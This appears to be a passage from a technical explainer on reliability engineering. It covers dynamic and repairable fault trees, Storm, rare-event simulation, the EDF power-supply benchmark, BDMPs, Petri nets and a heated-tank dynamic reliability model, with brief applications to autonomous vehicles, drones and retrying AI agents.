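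In the example computer, the power supply is such a module because it contains the priority-AND gate and shares nothing with the memory. Its chain gives a failure probability of 0.0132 within 100 hours. The remaining tree is an OR gate that combines this probability with the memory's 0.0952, so the computer's failure probability is 1 − 0.9868 × 0.9048 = 0.107, the same as before.

For larger static trees, Storm uses a binary decision diagram. This is a graph that tests one basic event at a time and branches on whether it has occurred, with identical branches merged. If an event has probability p, the calculation at its branching point is:

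P(failure) = p · P(failure, if the event occurs) + (1 − p) · P(failure, if it does not)

The result is exact even when the same event appears in several places in the tree, because the diagram tests each event only once on any route. For the earlier AND gate, whose two inputs are the same event, the formula correctly gives 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1.

If two independent modules have 1,000 states each, Storm needs 2,000 states in total to solve them separately, but up to a million to solve them in a joint chain. Basgöze and colleagues tested the method on 124 dynamic fault trees and solved nearly all of them within a second, several orders of magnitude faster than with a single chain.

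The test set favoured the method, though. Basgöze and colleagues made forty of the trees by replacing a single basic event in a static tree with a small dynamic tree. Another eight were adapted from the BMW study. At least one of those eight shrank to a single basic event because the entire tree was one dynamic module, so splitting it saved nothing. Designs with many shared computers and data links are likely to have this problem. Modularization also cannot produce a mean time to failure, because the modules' mean times do not determine the mean for the whole system.

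The method is attractive in practice to engineers who already have static trees. Zeller and Montrone (2021), in *Combination of Component Fault Trees and Markov Chains*, describe a version for Siemens in which each component has either a small static tree or a small Markov chain. They write that industry rarely uses dynamic fault trees because safety experts would first need training and nobody has worked out how to migrate existing models. Tolo and Andrews (2025), in *Modelling complexity in system safety*, likewise add models of dependencies to ordinary fault and event trees. They attribute the continued use of ordinary trees to a shortage of computationally feasible alternatives.

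### Simulation for times that are not exponential

All these calculations require constant failure rates, and therefore exponentially distributed times. They don't apply to a part that wears out or a repair that always takes at least an hour. According to *Rare event simulation for non-Markovian repairable fault trees* (Budde, Biagi and colleagues, 2019), no numerical methods exist for dynamic fault trees with non-exponential times.

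Monte Carlo simulation can still handle them. The program draws a random failure time for each part from whatever distribution the analyst chooses, applies the failures to the gates in order, and records whether the top event occurs. The share of runs in which it occurs is an estimate of its probability p. With n runs and a small p, the typical relative error of the estimate is:

relative error ≈ 1 / √(n · p)

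For a failure probability of 0.01, a relative error of 1 per cent takes about a million runs, which is easy, but rarer events are much harder. In the BMW study, the probability that a car with a fallback path becomes degraded and then fails within a one-hour drive is 6.5 × 10⁻⁹. Even a relative error of 10 per cent would take about 15 billion runs. *Rare-Event Estimation for Dynamic Fault Trees* (2016) similarly states that direct simulation of rare events needs at least 10⁹ to 10¹¹ runs, and uses importance sampling instead. This method raises the failure rates so that failures become common, then corrects the estimate by weighting each failed run by the ratio of its true probability to its probability under the raised rates.

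Budde and colleagues instead use a function that measures how close a state is to system failure, so the simulator can concentrate on the runs that come closest. An expert usually has to supply this function, but their method derives it automatically from the structure of the tree. The method handles repairs as well as failures. Budde and colleagues describe dynamic fault trees as widely adopted in industry, which contradicts Zeller and Montrone.

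A simulation gives a result with a stated statistical confidence, whereas Storm's bounds are certain for the given model. Ghadhab and colleagues chose Storm partly for that reason, since ISO 26262 calls for measures precise enough to tell one architecture from another. But if the parts age, a simulation with realistic failure times may well be closer to the truth than an exact solution with constant rates.

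### Equal failure rates, different time in degraded mode

Ghadhab and colleagues calculated several measures for a lifetime of 10,000 hours of operation.

| Design | Probability of system failure | Probability of failure or degraded mode | Mean time to failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triple redundancy | 0.016 | No degraded mode | 86,000 hours |
| Nominal plus safety path | 0.010 | 0.052 | 340,000 hours |
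| Main plus fallback path | 0.010 | 0.016 | 310,000 hours |
| Nominal plus safety path on a single driving computer | 0.060 | 0.060 | 69,000 hours |

The designs with a safety path and with a fallback path are equally likely to fail, but the first is about seven times as likely to become degraded, which leaves the driver with reduced functions. In both designs, almost all system failures happen without a degraded stage first. Subtracting those failures from the third column leaves a probability of becoming degraded of 0.042 with a safety path and 0.006 with a fallback path.

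A short calculation confirms that the difference comes from the assumed detection rates. A driving computer has 10⁻⁵ permanent faults per hour, and its detection mechanism fails at the same rate.

| Cause of degraded mode within 10,000 hours | Nominal path, 60 per cent coverage | Main path, 99 per cent coverage |
|---|---|---|
| A fault that the mechanism does not cover | 0.039 | 0.001 |
| A covered fault after the mechanism has broken down | 0.003 | 0.005 |
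| Either | 0.042 | 0.006 |

The totals match the published results. For the nominal path, most of the risk comes from faults that the mechanism never covers, so a static tree would be accurate enough. Order matters for the main path, where most of the risk comes from a mechanism that broke down earlier. An ordinary AND gate ignores order and would put that contribution at 0.009, almost twice the correct figure. As a monitor gets better at catching faults, a larger share of the remaining risk comes from the monitor having already failed.

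The failure probabilities are equal because both designs need all four actuators to work, and each actuator fails at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. Together the actuators contribute 0.004 of the total of 0.010, regardless of the computers. Redundant paths also give no protection against a fault in a computer they share. The last design in the table of results has a safety path, but a fault in its only driving computer stops both paths, so the car fails before it can become degraded.

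Ghadhab and colleagues warn that the comparison between designs holds only for their illustrative failure rates. Even the best designs in the table average 10⁻⁶ failures per hour, while grade D, which applies to vehicle guidance, allows at most 10⁻⁸ residual hardware failures per hour.

### Wrong decisions on working hardware

A more serious limitation for AI is that Ghadhab and colleagues assumed that functions such as perception have no systematic faults, so every failure in their results starts in the hardware. If the perception software misses a pedestrian while all the chips work correctly, the tree registers no failure. Car safety standards make the same division. *Bayesian Validation Based Fault Tree Analysis for Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025) explains that ISO 26262 mainly covers hardware and software malfunctions, while ISO 21448 covers hazards from the limited performance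 of a system that has no fault.

The tree can represent such errors, because each function can have a basic event for an internal fault. But the event needs a rate, and the chance of missing a pedestrian changes with the light, the weather and the scene. Redundant paths may also share errors. If three paths run the same perception model on similar sensor data, all three may miss the same pedestrian, and the voter will accept their shared result. In the best designs, the hardware causes about one failure per million hours, so shared perception errors would dominate the risk unless they were rarer than that.

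Recent work on drones mostly has the same gap. In *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems*, Pekaric, Groner and colleagues (2026) combine faults and cyberattacks in one tree, convert it into a dynamic fault tree and solve it with Storm. The trees cannot represent the drone's changing state, so a program generates them from the drone's current components and data flow. In the example that introduces the method, a drone crashes into a person because of a damaged rotor, lost messages or a "miscalculation". The miscalculation is a single basic event with an assumed probability of 0.2, so the tree does not model when or why the software goes wrong.

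*A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) skips the tree and starts with a Markov chain of three states: nominal, degraded and hazardous. It approximates the rate of hazardous failures as:

λ(hazardous) ≈ λ(flight controller) · (1 − C) + λ(monitor hardware)

Here C is the share of faults that the safety monitor catches, and the target is a rate below 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. If the flight controller failed once in 10,000 hours, the monitor would have to catch more than 99.9 per cent of its faults. The degraded state covers hardware faults that the monitor has detected, so the chain does not model software that sends a fully working drone on a dangerous route.

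Daya and Lazakis (2024), in *Systems reliability and data driven analysis for marine machinery maintenance planning*, use a dynamic fault tree to identify the critical components of ship machinery. They use machine learning in their analysis, but the system whose failures they model doesn't include it. Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Modeling of Fault Propagation in Software-Hardware Coupled Intelligent Ship Systems*, model how faults spread between the software and hardware of autonomous ships, but they use Petri nets and dynamic Bayesian networks instead of a dynamic fault tree.

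Several studies of cars quantify perception errors. *Advancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025) attributes 46 of every 100 failures to perception, chiefly to undetected and misclassified objects. However, the study assigned its failure rates to keep the total within 100 failures per billion hours. The figure is therefore a limit that perception would have to meet, and it doesn't show how often perception actually fails.

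Two other approaches let the probability of an error depend on circumstances. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) includes imperfect perception and safety monitors, and extends the calculation of fatal accidents from one operating condition to a set of them. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025) updates the risk during the drive. It uses a tool called SafeML to detect when the data a car receives differ from its model's training data, and feeds the resulting confidence level into a Bayesian network. The study demonstrates this on traffic sign recognition in a simulated platoon of vehicles. This method suits an AI system better than a constant failure rate, but it helps only with errors accompanied by a detectable shift in the data.

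The closest recent counterpart to the BMW study is *Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems* (Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues, 2026). The researchers worked with the company TTTech Auto and used a relative of Petri nets to compare four designs for automated motorway driving, including triple redundancy. In their baseline, a failed driving channel goes silent in 70 per cent of cases and produces unsafe commands in the other 30 per cent. One failure in eight has a common cause that can affect several channels at once, so two wrong channels can agree and outvote a correct one.

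They also let correct channels disagree. Their triple-redundant design runs different software in each channel, which makes shared errors less likely but means that three healthy channels may produce three different plans. Without a majority, the car attempts an emergency stop, which succeeds with probability 0.85. At the highest disagreement rate they tried, 10⁻⁴ per hour, failed stops lead to an unsafe state at a rate of 0.15 × 10⁻⁴ = 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. This is higher than the failure rate of any single component in the model, which is at most 10⁻⁵ per hour. At that disagreement rate, triple redundancy was the least safe design, although at low disagreement rates it kept the car running longest.

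A model can therefore include wrong outputs and failures without a fault, but someone still has to supply the failure rates. Drago and colleagues gave similar components the same failure rate in every design because they had no established data to distinguish them. They also left out repair, recovery and delays in detecting a fault, which they acknowledge could change the timing of failures and the results.

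## Repair and recovery in an emergency power supply

Drago and colleagues left repair out of their model, which is reasonable for a single drive in a car but not for the emergency power supply of a nuclear plant. That supply has to work for years, and it stays reliable largely because technicians fix one failed source before the next one fails. In *A Benchmark on Reliability of Complex Discrete Systems*, Bouissou (2017) described such a supply for the French electricity company EDF and invited other researchers to calculate how likely it is to fail. The layout comes from a real French plant. Bouissou made up the failure and repair rates to protect confidential data, but kept their orders of magnitude realistic.

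### Races between failure and repair

The supply feeds essential equipment through two conductors and fails if both lose power. Power normally comes from the plant itself or from the outside grid. If the grid connection fails, the plant should reduce its output to supply only itself, which engineers call house load. If that fails too, two diesel generators start, and a combustion turbine is the last resort. These standby sources are cold spares, but they may fail to start.

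| Source and type of failure | Chance of not starting | Failures per hour in use | Mean repair time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both outside lines, from bad weather | – | 0.000001 | 200 hours |
| House load | 0.2 | 0.1 | 20 hours, once the grid is back |
| One diesel, minor fault | – | 0.002 | 10 hours |
| One diesel, major fault | 0.002 | 0.0005 | 200 hours |
| Both diesels, from a common cause | 0.0002 | 0.00005 | 400 hours |
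| Combustion turbine | 0.002 | 0.001 | 200 hours |

Bouissou, Khan and colleagues (2020) solved the benchmark with several programs in *Various Ways to Quantify BDMPs*. The probability that the supply fails within 10,000 hours, a little over a year, is about 0.000038. If nobody repairs anything, it is 0.36, more than nine thousand times higher. Repair keeps returning the system to its original state, so the probability of failure grows roughly in proportion to time. Without repair, failures accumulate, and extending the period from 100 to 1,000 hours multiplies the probability by about 2,300.

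Repair helps because each further failure has to happen before an earlier one is put right. If a part fails at rate λ and the repair that would end the danger happens at rate μ, then:

P(failure comes before repair) = λ / (λ + μ)

In the most probable sequence that Bouissou found, bad weather disables both lines, house load starts but then fails, a common fault stops both diesels, and the turbine fails. With the rates in the table, the probability that house load fails before the lines return is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.005) = 0.95. The probability that the common fault then stops the diesels before the lines return or either diesel fails alone is 0.005, and the probability that the turbine then fails before the lines or the diesels return is 0.12. Multiplying these by 0.01 for the bad weather and 0.8 for a successful switch to house load gives between 4 and 5 in a million, more than a tenth of the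 total.

If technicians restored the lines in 20 hours on average instead of 200, this sequence would be about 50 times less likely, because the shorter outage changes the odds in all three later races. Bouissou and colleagues made the same change in the full model, and the system's failure probability fell by a factor of ten. This total fell less than the probability of the single sequence because faster line repair doesn't affect other causes of power loss.

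The order of failures matters here as well. For 100 hours without repair, a static tree gives a failure probability eight times that of the dynamic models. The most important combinations contain four or five failures. Five failures can occur in 120 orders, and the static tree counts all of them, although the standby arrangement allows only one or two. Over 10,000 hours without repair, the static result is only 13 per cent too high.

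### Nonrecovery curves

Nuclear plant analysts often describe the return of outside power with a nonrecovery curve, S(t), the probability that power has not returned after t hours. If power returns at a constant rate r, then S(t) = e^(−rt).

*Analysis of Loss-of-Offsite-Power Events 2023 Update* (Johnson and Ma, 2024) fitted curves to 85 losses of outside power at US nuclear plants between 1997 and 2023. After a failure in the grid, the probability that power is still out is 0.223 at 4 hours and 0.019 at 24 hours. After a loss due to weather, the probabilities are 0.587 at 4 hours and 0.248 at 24 hours.

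Neither curve fits a constant recovery rate. A constant rate that matched the grid curve at 4 hours would give a probability of 0.0001 that the grid is still out at 24 hours, about 150 times too low. Recovery slows as an outage goes on, presumably because outages that are easy to fix end first. The exact shape of the curves deserves some caution, though, because Johnson and Ma wanted a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail. They used data going back to 1997 because the data from 2009 onward did not fit one.

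A small example shows how analysts use these curves, and how they can misuse them. Outside power fails at time 0 and returns at a constant rate of 0.25 per hour. A generator takes over, and over the next 24 hours it fails at a rate of 0.002 per hour. Damage follows 4 hours after the generator fails unless outside power is back by then. The quick method multiplies the probability that the generator fails by the probability that power is still out at 4 hours:

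(1 − e^(−0.002·24)) × e^(−0.25·4) = 0.047 × 0.368 = 0.017

This treats the generator as if it always failed at time 0. If it fails at hour 10, outside power has to stay out until hour 14 to cause damage, and the probability of such a long outage is only 0.03. The correct method adds up the results for every possible failure time x:

P(damage) = ∫₀²⁴ 0.002·e^(−0.002x) · e^(−0.25(x+4)) dx = e^(−1) · (0.002/0.252) · (1 − e^(−0.252·24)) = 0.0029

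The quick method therefore overestimates the risk by a factor of about six. The size of the error depends on the curve, as the same calculation with Johnson and Ma's data shows.

| How outside power returns | Still out at 4 hours | Multiplication | Integral | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate of 0.25 per hour | 0.368 | 0.017 | 0.0029 | 5.9 times |
| US grid failures | 0.223 | 0.010 | 0.0027 | 3.9 times |
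| US weather losses | 0.587 | 0.028 | 0.016 | 1.7 times |

If power usually returns within a few hours, a generator that fails late in the day rarely does harm, and the quick method is badly wrong. After a storm, power may well be out all day, so it matters much less when the generator fails.

Analysts can correct this without abandoning their static trees. *Convolution correction factor adjustments on static PRA models for event assessment* (Knudsen, Wood and colleagues, 2017) describes a method in the risk assessment program SAPHIRE that calculates the exact integral, divides it by the static result, and applies the ratio to the relevant combinations of failures in the tree. For the generator above, the ratio is 0.17. Knudsen and colleagues warn that the ratio has to be recalculated if a component's condition changes, because an old ratio can make the result too high or too low. According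 to *Loss of Offsite Power Modeling* (Buell, 2015), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's models include such corrections for up to four generators that fail while running, but leave generator repair out of the integral.

Rodi (2012), in *Algorithms for Incorporation of Dynamic Recovery in Estimating Frequency of Critical Station*, added that repair to the integral. With one generator, this means multiplying by the probability that technicians have not fixed it within the 4 hours. If repairs take ten hours on average at a constant rate, that probability is e^(−0.4) = 0.67, and the probability of damage falls from 0.0029 to 0.0020. With several generators, the 4 hours start when the last one fails, so technicians have had longer to work on those that failed earlier. For the three generators at the South Texas Project plant, including both kinds of recovery cut Rodi's estimate of a critical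 blackout by 88 per cent.

Rodi's integral lets each generator fail only once, so it leaves out cases where a generator recovers and fails again. This omission is minor over 24 hours but more serious over longer periods. Rodi also questions the 24-hour period, which is based on the assumption that workers can bring in replacement equipment within a day. At Fukushima in 2011, workers could not get through by road.

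### What repair does to a priority-AND gate

A static tree handles independent repairs easily, since its gates depend only on which parts are currently down. The output of a dynamic gate also depends on what happened earlier, so the modeller needs a rule for how a repair affects that history. Most definitions of dynamic fault trees avoid the problem by letting each part fail only once. For this reason, Bouissou and colleagues could run Storm's fault tree solver only on the version of the benchmark without repair.

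The priority-AND gate for the computer with backup power becomes fail-safe if the mains fails while the switch still works. Suppose the mains then comes back, the switch breaks a month later, and the mains fails again. The computer goes down, but the gate still registers no failure.

The error can be large. If the switch and the mains each fail at a rate of 0.001 per hour and take ten hours to repair on average, the mains fails about ten times over 10,000 hours, and each time the switch is down with probability 0.01.

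| Rule for the gate | Probability that it fails within 10,000 hours |
|---|---|
| No repairs | 0.50 |
| Repairs, but the gate stays fail-safe once the mains has failed first | 0.010 |
| Repairs, and the gate starts afresh when the mains returns | 0.093 |

Adding repairs to the parts without changing the gate moves the estimate from five times too high to nine times too low.

The modeller also has to decide when a failed gate recovers. In *A compositional semantics for Repairable Fault Trees with general distributions* (Monti, D'Argenio and Budde, 2019), a priority-AND gate recovers when its last input does. For the computer, the gate stays failed until the mains supply returns, even though a working switch could already have moved the computer to backup. If the gate recovered as soon as either part did, an average failure would last 5 hours instead of 10. But the paper's rule is right for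 a fire alarm that was broken when a fire started, because fixing the alarm does not put out the fire. It also suits the lost file, since restarting the check does not bring the file back.

Other gates need new rules too. Monti and colleagues' spare gate releases the spare when the main part works again. Their functional dependency makes the dependent parts unavailable, rather than failed, until the trigger recovers. The dependency rule fits a power cut but not a flood, because flooded machines stay ruined after the water has gone.

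The rules must also cover who does the repairs. If one technician looks after several parts, repairing one delays repairs to the others, so the parts are no longer independent. Repairable fault trees represent the technician with a repair box, which fixes one part at a time in a set order. In an example from Budde and colleagues, the box fixes a high-voltage cabinet first, then the main part, and the spare last.

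Repair also makes the computation harder, because the system can fail and recover any number of times. Without repair, failures only accumulate, so every sequence ends. Analysts can still explore sequences up to some limit and bound the rest, as Storm does with its frontier, but Bouissou and colleagues note that the bounds stay close only over short periods. Monti and colleagues add that minimal combinations of failures, the usual result of a static analysis, are of little use once parts can recover.

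### A Markov process on every leaf

The Boolean logic driven Markov process (BDMP), which Bouissou and Bon introduced in 2003, is one way to avoid these problems. It looks like a fault tree, but each basic event, or leaf, is a small Markov chain with its own failures and repairs. A leaf usually has two modes, standby and required, with different failure rates. Triggers, drawn as dotted arrows, switch leaves between these modes. When the event at the start of a trigger occurs, all the leaves below the gate at its other end become required, and they return to standby when the event ends.

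Bouissou and colleagues illustrate this with three parts. The first does the work, the second takes over if the first fails, and the third takes over if both are down. The BDMP is an AND gate over the three parts with two triggers, one from the first part to the pair of backups and one from the second part to the third.

From this diagram, a program derives a Markov chain with five states. In four of them, exactly one part is running, and in the fifth, all three have failed. When a part comes back from repair, it takes over again from any part with lower priority. To calculate the risk, EDF's program Figseq uses an approximation that works well when repairs are much faster than failures:

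P(system failure by time t) ≈ 1 − e^(−Λεt)

Here Λ is the rate at which the system leaves the state in which everything works, and ε is the probability that it then fails before returning to that state. Suppose each part fails at a rate of 0.001 per hour in use and takes ten hours to repair. Then Λ is 0.001, ε is 0.00005, and the probability of losing all three parts within 10,000 hours is 0.0005. Without repair, that probability would be 0.997. With repair but all three parts running all the time, it would be about 0.003, six times the standby figure, because three running parts can fail in six orders, while the standby parts can fail in only one.

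The program also ignores further failures inside a failed subsystem until that subsystem works again. This is usually realistic, since idle or disconnected equipment rarely breaks, and it greatly reduces the number of sequences to explore.

### Places, tokens and timed transitions

A stochastic Petri net describes the same system without a tree. Its places, drawn as circles, can hold tokens. Its transitions, drawn as bars, move tokens from one place to another after a random delay. The positions of the tokens at any moment represent the state of the system. Junges and colleagues used such nets to compare the rules for dynamic gates, but engineers also build them directly.

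The net needs six places, "working" and "failed" for each of the three parts. Each part has one token. A failure transition moves the token from "working" to "failed" at a rate of 0.001 per hour, and a repair transition moves it back at 0.1 per hour. Conditions called guards replace the triggers. The second part's failure transition is active only while the first part's "working" place is empty, and the third part's is active only while the other two "working" places are both empty. This net has the same Markov chain as the BDMP, so the result is again 0.0005.

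If only one technician is available, the modeller adds a place with a single token to represent the technician. Each repair takes the token when it starts and returns it when it ends, so a second failed part has to wait until the first is repaired. This doubles the probability of losing all three parts to 0.001.

*Transient Evaluation of Non-Markovian Models by Stochastic State Classes and Simulation* (2024) uses a net to model a small power supply with mains, a battery and diesel generators. The mains and the battery share a repair box and feed a priority-AND gate. The net has separate places for "the battery failed first" and "the gate has failed", and each repair transition updates them explicitly, so the modeller decides exactly what a repair does to the gate. But a reader has to follow several places and transitions to find a rule that a fault tree expresses with one symbol.

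### Readability against flexibility

The best argument for BDMPs is how well they work on a large, realistic system. The benchmark has 81 basic events, and its full Markov chain would have about 2 × 10²⁴ states. The BDMP diagram still looks like a fault tree and grows only in proportion to the system. Figseq found the 106 most probable failure sequences in 20 seconds on a laptop. An engineer can read each sequence and judge whether it makes sense, which Bouissou calls "the only way to gain confidence in the model".

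Size is still a limit, since the largest BDMPs Figseq had solved by 2020 had about 300 basic events. For whole plants, Bouissou and colleagues recommend a faster method that treats one failure as the start of the accident and the rest as failures of barriers, which may occur in any order. On the benchmark it took about a second, but its result was 3.5 times too high.

Petri nets are better for details that do not fit the standard leaves and triggers. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015) lists such details as tests that miss some faults, repairs that introduce new faults, and staggered tests of different parts. Its net runs in GRIF, a commercial program that allows any distribution of delays because it simulates the net. If all the delays are exponential, other programs can solve a net exactly, including GreatSPN, which is described in *30 years of GreatSPN*.

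On the benchmark, EDF's simulator needed 82 minutes and 20 million runs to estimate the failure probability to within about 8 per cent. But it could model the benchmark's battery exactly, with its fixed life of one hour. Figseq accepts only exponential delays, so Bouissou replaced the hour with two exponential stages averaging half an hour each. This hardly changed the result because the battery contributes little to the risk. Approximating a fixed delay this way would need more care if the delay decided the outcome.

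Engineers can also attach Petri nets to a BDMP in EDF's software, but fewer solvers can then handle the model. According to RWTH Aachen University's *Paper at EDCC 2020*, Khan, Katoen and Bouissou used Petri nets to define the meaning of BDMPs. The university's *Paper at PRDC 2021* describes a translation from BDMPs to repairable dynamic fault trees, which Khan and Katoen checked with Storm. For a system of standby parts with independent repairs, a BDMP is probably the better choice because more people can check it. A Petri net is worth the extra work when repairs need the same people at the same time or depend on each other.

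### When a retry counts as a repair

In these models, a repaired part is as good as new, so a diesel generator that comes back into service has the same failure rate as before the fault. For an agent, the obvious counterpart of a repair is a retry. The comparison works if a tool call fails because the network was briefly down, since the second call has the same chance of success as any other.

Retrying a failed command does not correct an agent's wrong belief. Suppose an agent believes that a folder contains only duplicates, and its command to delete the folder fails. A retry may fix the command, but the belief is still in the agent's working memory, so the agent is now more likely to delete files that it should keep.

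Treating every retry as a repair can make the estimated risk much too low. Suppose an agent fails at 30 per cent of tasks on the first attempt. If all the failures were independent, temporary faults, three attempts would reduce the failure rate to 0.3³ = 0.027. But suppose that in 10 per cent of tasks the agent has a wrong belief that persists through every retry, and that temporary faults account for the rest of the first failures. Three attempts then leave a failure rate of 0.11, about four times as high, and further attempts cannot bring it below 0.10.

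One repair in the benchmark has the same kind of condition, because technicians cannot restore house load until the grid is back. Bouissou represents this with a single repairer who always fixes the grid first. In a Petri net for an agent, "wrong belief" would be a separate place, and a guard would stop a retry from returning the agent to a sound state while that place holds a token. The model would then need a separate rate for correcting the belief, measured on real agents.

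Restarting with an empty memory removes an agent's mistaken belief only if the belief was stored nowhere else. If the agent wrote "duplicates, safe to delete" in a notes file, the next run may read the note and act on it. If a misleading folder name caused the mistake, a fresh copy of the same model may well make it again, because the name is still there. Even a complete correction does not bring back the files the agent has already deleted. Restoring them from a backup is a separate repair with its own nonrecovery curve.

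## Failures that depend on a physical process, shown on a heated tank

A diesel generator in the power supply benchmark fails at the same rate however hot it runs. In many plants, though, a part fails sooner when it is hot, and it may be hot because another part has already failed. Engineers call the study of such systems dynamic reliability, and for decades they have tested its methods on a heated tank. Aldemir described the tank in 1987 with only the liquid level changing, and Marseguerra and Zio added the temperature in the mid-1990s. Researchers still use it. For example, *Conformal Quantitative Predictive Monitoring of STL Requirements for Stochastic Processes* (2022) uses a version of the tank to test a method for predicting whether a system will meet its requirements.

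### Two pumps, a valve and a heater

The version of the tank in de Saporta and Zhang's *Predictive maintenance for the heated hold-up tank* (2012) has two inlet pumps, an outlet valve, a heater and a controller that reacts to the liquid level.

| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10 metres | The tank overflows and the run ends |
| 8 metres | The controller stops both pumps and opens the valve |
| 6 metres | The controller starts both pumps and closes the valve |
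| 4 metres | The tank counts as dry and the run ends |

A run also ends if the liquid reaches 100°C. At the start the level is 7 metres, the first pump is running, the second is off and the valve is open. Two equations describe how the level h and the temperature θ change per hour:

dh/dt = 1.5 · (v₁ + v₂ − v₃)

dθ/dt = [1.5 · (v₁ + v₂) · (15 − θ) + 23.9] / h

Here v₁ and v₂ are 1 for a running pump and 0 for a stopped one, and v₃ is 1 if the valve is open. Each pump raises the level by 1.5 metres an hour, and the open valve lowers it by the same amount. The incoming liquid is at 15°C, and the number 23.9 represents the heater. With one pump running, the temperature settles at 30.9°C, its starting value. With both pumps off and the level at 8 metres, the liquid warms by 3°C an hour.

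The pumps and the valve can each stick on or off, and a stuck part stays stuck. Their failure rates all depend on the temperature through the same factor:

a(θ) = 0.8 · e^(0.0576(θ − 20)) + 0.2 · e^(−0.230(θ − 20))

The factor is 1 at 20°C, 1.5 at the starting temperature and 80 at 100°C. This creates a feedback loop, because the parts determine the level and the temperature, and the temperature determines how soon the parts fail.

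At 20°C, the rates are 0.0023 per hour for the first pump, 0.0029 for the second and 0.0016 for the valve. De Saporta and Zhang treat these as each part's total failure rate, which gives the first pump an average life of 438 hours. Earlier published results for the tank fit only if each part sticks on at this rate and sticks off at the same rate, which halves its average life. The calculations below use the second reading.

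The controller can also fail. It acts with probability 0.8 each time the level reaches 6 or 8 metres, and once it fails, it never works again. De Saporta and Zhang simulated 100,000 runs of up to 1,000 hours without maintenance. The tank overflowed in 54.55 per cent of the runs, ran dry in 16.65 per cent and overheated in 9.13 per cent.

### A version that a static tree can handle

Zhang, Gonzalez and colleagues (2008), in *Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Dynamic Reliability*, state that fault trees and event trees cannot correctly model a process like this one. That claim is too strong for the first case they studied, in which the controller never fails and the temperature has no effect.

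In that case, the tank overflows only if the controller has no way left to stop the level rising. This happens if both pumps have stuck on, or if the valve has stuck shut and at least one pump has stuck on. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that each pump has stuck on, and p₃ is the probability that the valve has stuck shut, a static tree gives:

P(overflow) = p₁p₂ + p₃ · (p₁ + p₂ − 2p₁p₂)

| Time | Static tree | Simulation by Zhang and colleagues | Their Petri net |
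|---|---|---|---|
| 200 hours | 0.203 | 0.213 | 0.202 |
| 600 hours | 0.437 | 0.439 | 0.438 |
| 1,000 hours | 0.486 | 0.486 | 0.486 |

The static tree works because the level takes only an hour or two to reach a limit, while failures are usually hundreds of hours apart. The order of the failures makes no difference, and the delay between the last failure and the overflow barely affects the result.

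The first pump is more likely to stick on as the liquid heats up. If the valve sticks shut and the controller stops both pumps at 8 metres, the liquid takes 23 hours to reach 100°C. The probability that the first pump sticks on during those 23 hours is 0.44, compared with 0.07 over the same time in a tank that stays at 30.9°C. A static tree has only one probability for "first pump sticks on", but the right value depends on which other parts failed and when. An analyst could define a separate event for a pump in a warming tank and calculate its probability outside the tree, but would need many such events, because the tank can reach 74 different combinations of part and controller states and can enter most of them at many different temperatures.

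A fallible controller causes a different problem, because each new demand is another chance for it to fail. In one of de Saporta and Zhang's simulated runs, the first pump sticks off after 12.94 hours, and the level falls to 6 metres. The controller starts the second pump and closes the valve, so the level climbs to 8 metres, where the controller reverses both settings and the level falls again. Each trip between the limits takes 80 minutes and ends with a new demand on the controller. A full day brings 18 demands, and the controller survives them all with probability 0.8¹⁸, or 0.018.

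After 17.38 hours, however, the second pump sticks on. When the level next reaches 8 metres, the controller opens the valve, and the outflow exactly balances the stuck pump, so the level stays constant for more than five days. The second failure makes the tank safer by ending the demands on the controller. In a tree made only of AND and OR gates, an extra failure cannot turn a failed system back into a working one or lower the probability of the top event.

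### Flow, jump rate and jump rule

Devooght and Smidts developed a theory for such systems in nuclear safety, under the name probabilistic dynamics. Its modern form is the piecewise deterministic Markov process, a broader class of models that Davis introduced in the 1980s. The state has two parts. The mode m lists the condition of every part, such as "first pump running, second off, valve stuck shut, controller working". The position x contains the quantities that change continuously, which for the tank are the level and the temperature. Three ingredients then define the process:

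- The flow φ gives the position at any later time as long as the mode does not change. For the tank, it is the solution of the two equations above.
- The jump rate λ is the hazard rate of leaving the present mode, which is the sum of the rates of all the failures that can still happen.
- The jump rule Q gives the probabilities of the possible new states once a jump occurs.

Nothing is random between jumps. If T is the time until the next jump, starting from mode m and position x, its survival formula is:

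P(T > t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ λ(m, φ(m, x, s)) ds)  if t < t*

P(T > t) = 0  if t ≥ t*

The expression φ(m, x, s) is the position after s hours without a jump, so the integral adds up the hazard rate along the path that the level and temperature follow. The time t* is when that path reaches a threshold, which forces a jump.

Just after the valve sticks shut, the temperature is constant and the two pumps have a combined hazard rate of 0.0156 per hour. The level reaches 8 metres after 40 minutes, so t* is two-thirds of an hour. With probability 0.99, neither pump fails before then and the next jump happens at exactly 40 minutes. Chraibi, Dutfoy and colleagues (2017) explain in *On the Optimal Importance Process for Piecewise Deterministic Markov Process* that the distribution of the jump time is partly continuous and partly concentrated on a single moment. In an ordinary continuous-time Markov chain,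 the probability of a jump at any particular moment is zero.

If the controller then stops both pumps, the hazard rate climbs from 0.0156 to 0.82 per hour as the tank heats. The integral of the hazard rate over the 23.1 hours the tank takes to reach 100°C is 4.7, so the probability that both pumps still work then is e^(−4.7), or 0.009. If the hazard rate stayed at its starting value, the probability would be 0.70.

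The jump rule depends on the kind of jump. At a threshold, the controller acts with probability 0.8 and fails with probability 0.2. At a random failure, the probability of each possible failure is its share of the total hazard rate. For example, when only the two pumps can still fail, the probability that the next failure is the second pump sticking on is 0.28. The level and temperature do not change at the moment of a jump.

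The same ingredients determine how the probability of each state changes over time. If p(m, x) is the probability density of being in mode m at position x, and f(m, x) is the rate at which the position changes there, then away from the thresholds:

∂p(m, x)/∂t = −∇·[f(m, x) · p(m, x)] − λ(m, x) · p(m, x) + Σₙ λₙₘ(x) · p(n, x)

The first term on the right is how much probability the flow carries to or from x. The second is how much leaves mode m through failures, and the third is how much arrives from every other mode n, at rate λₙₘ. Goudenège (2014), in *Numerical methods for piecewise deterministic Markov processes with boundary*, interprets this kind of equation as conservation of probability and adds a term for the jumps at thresholds.

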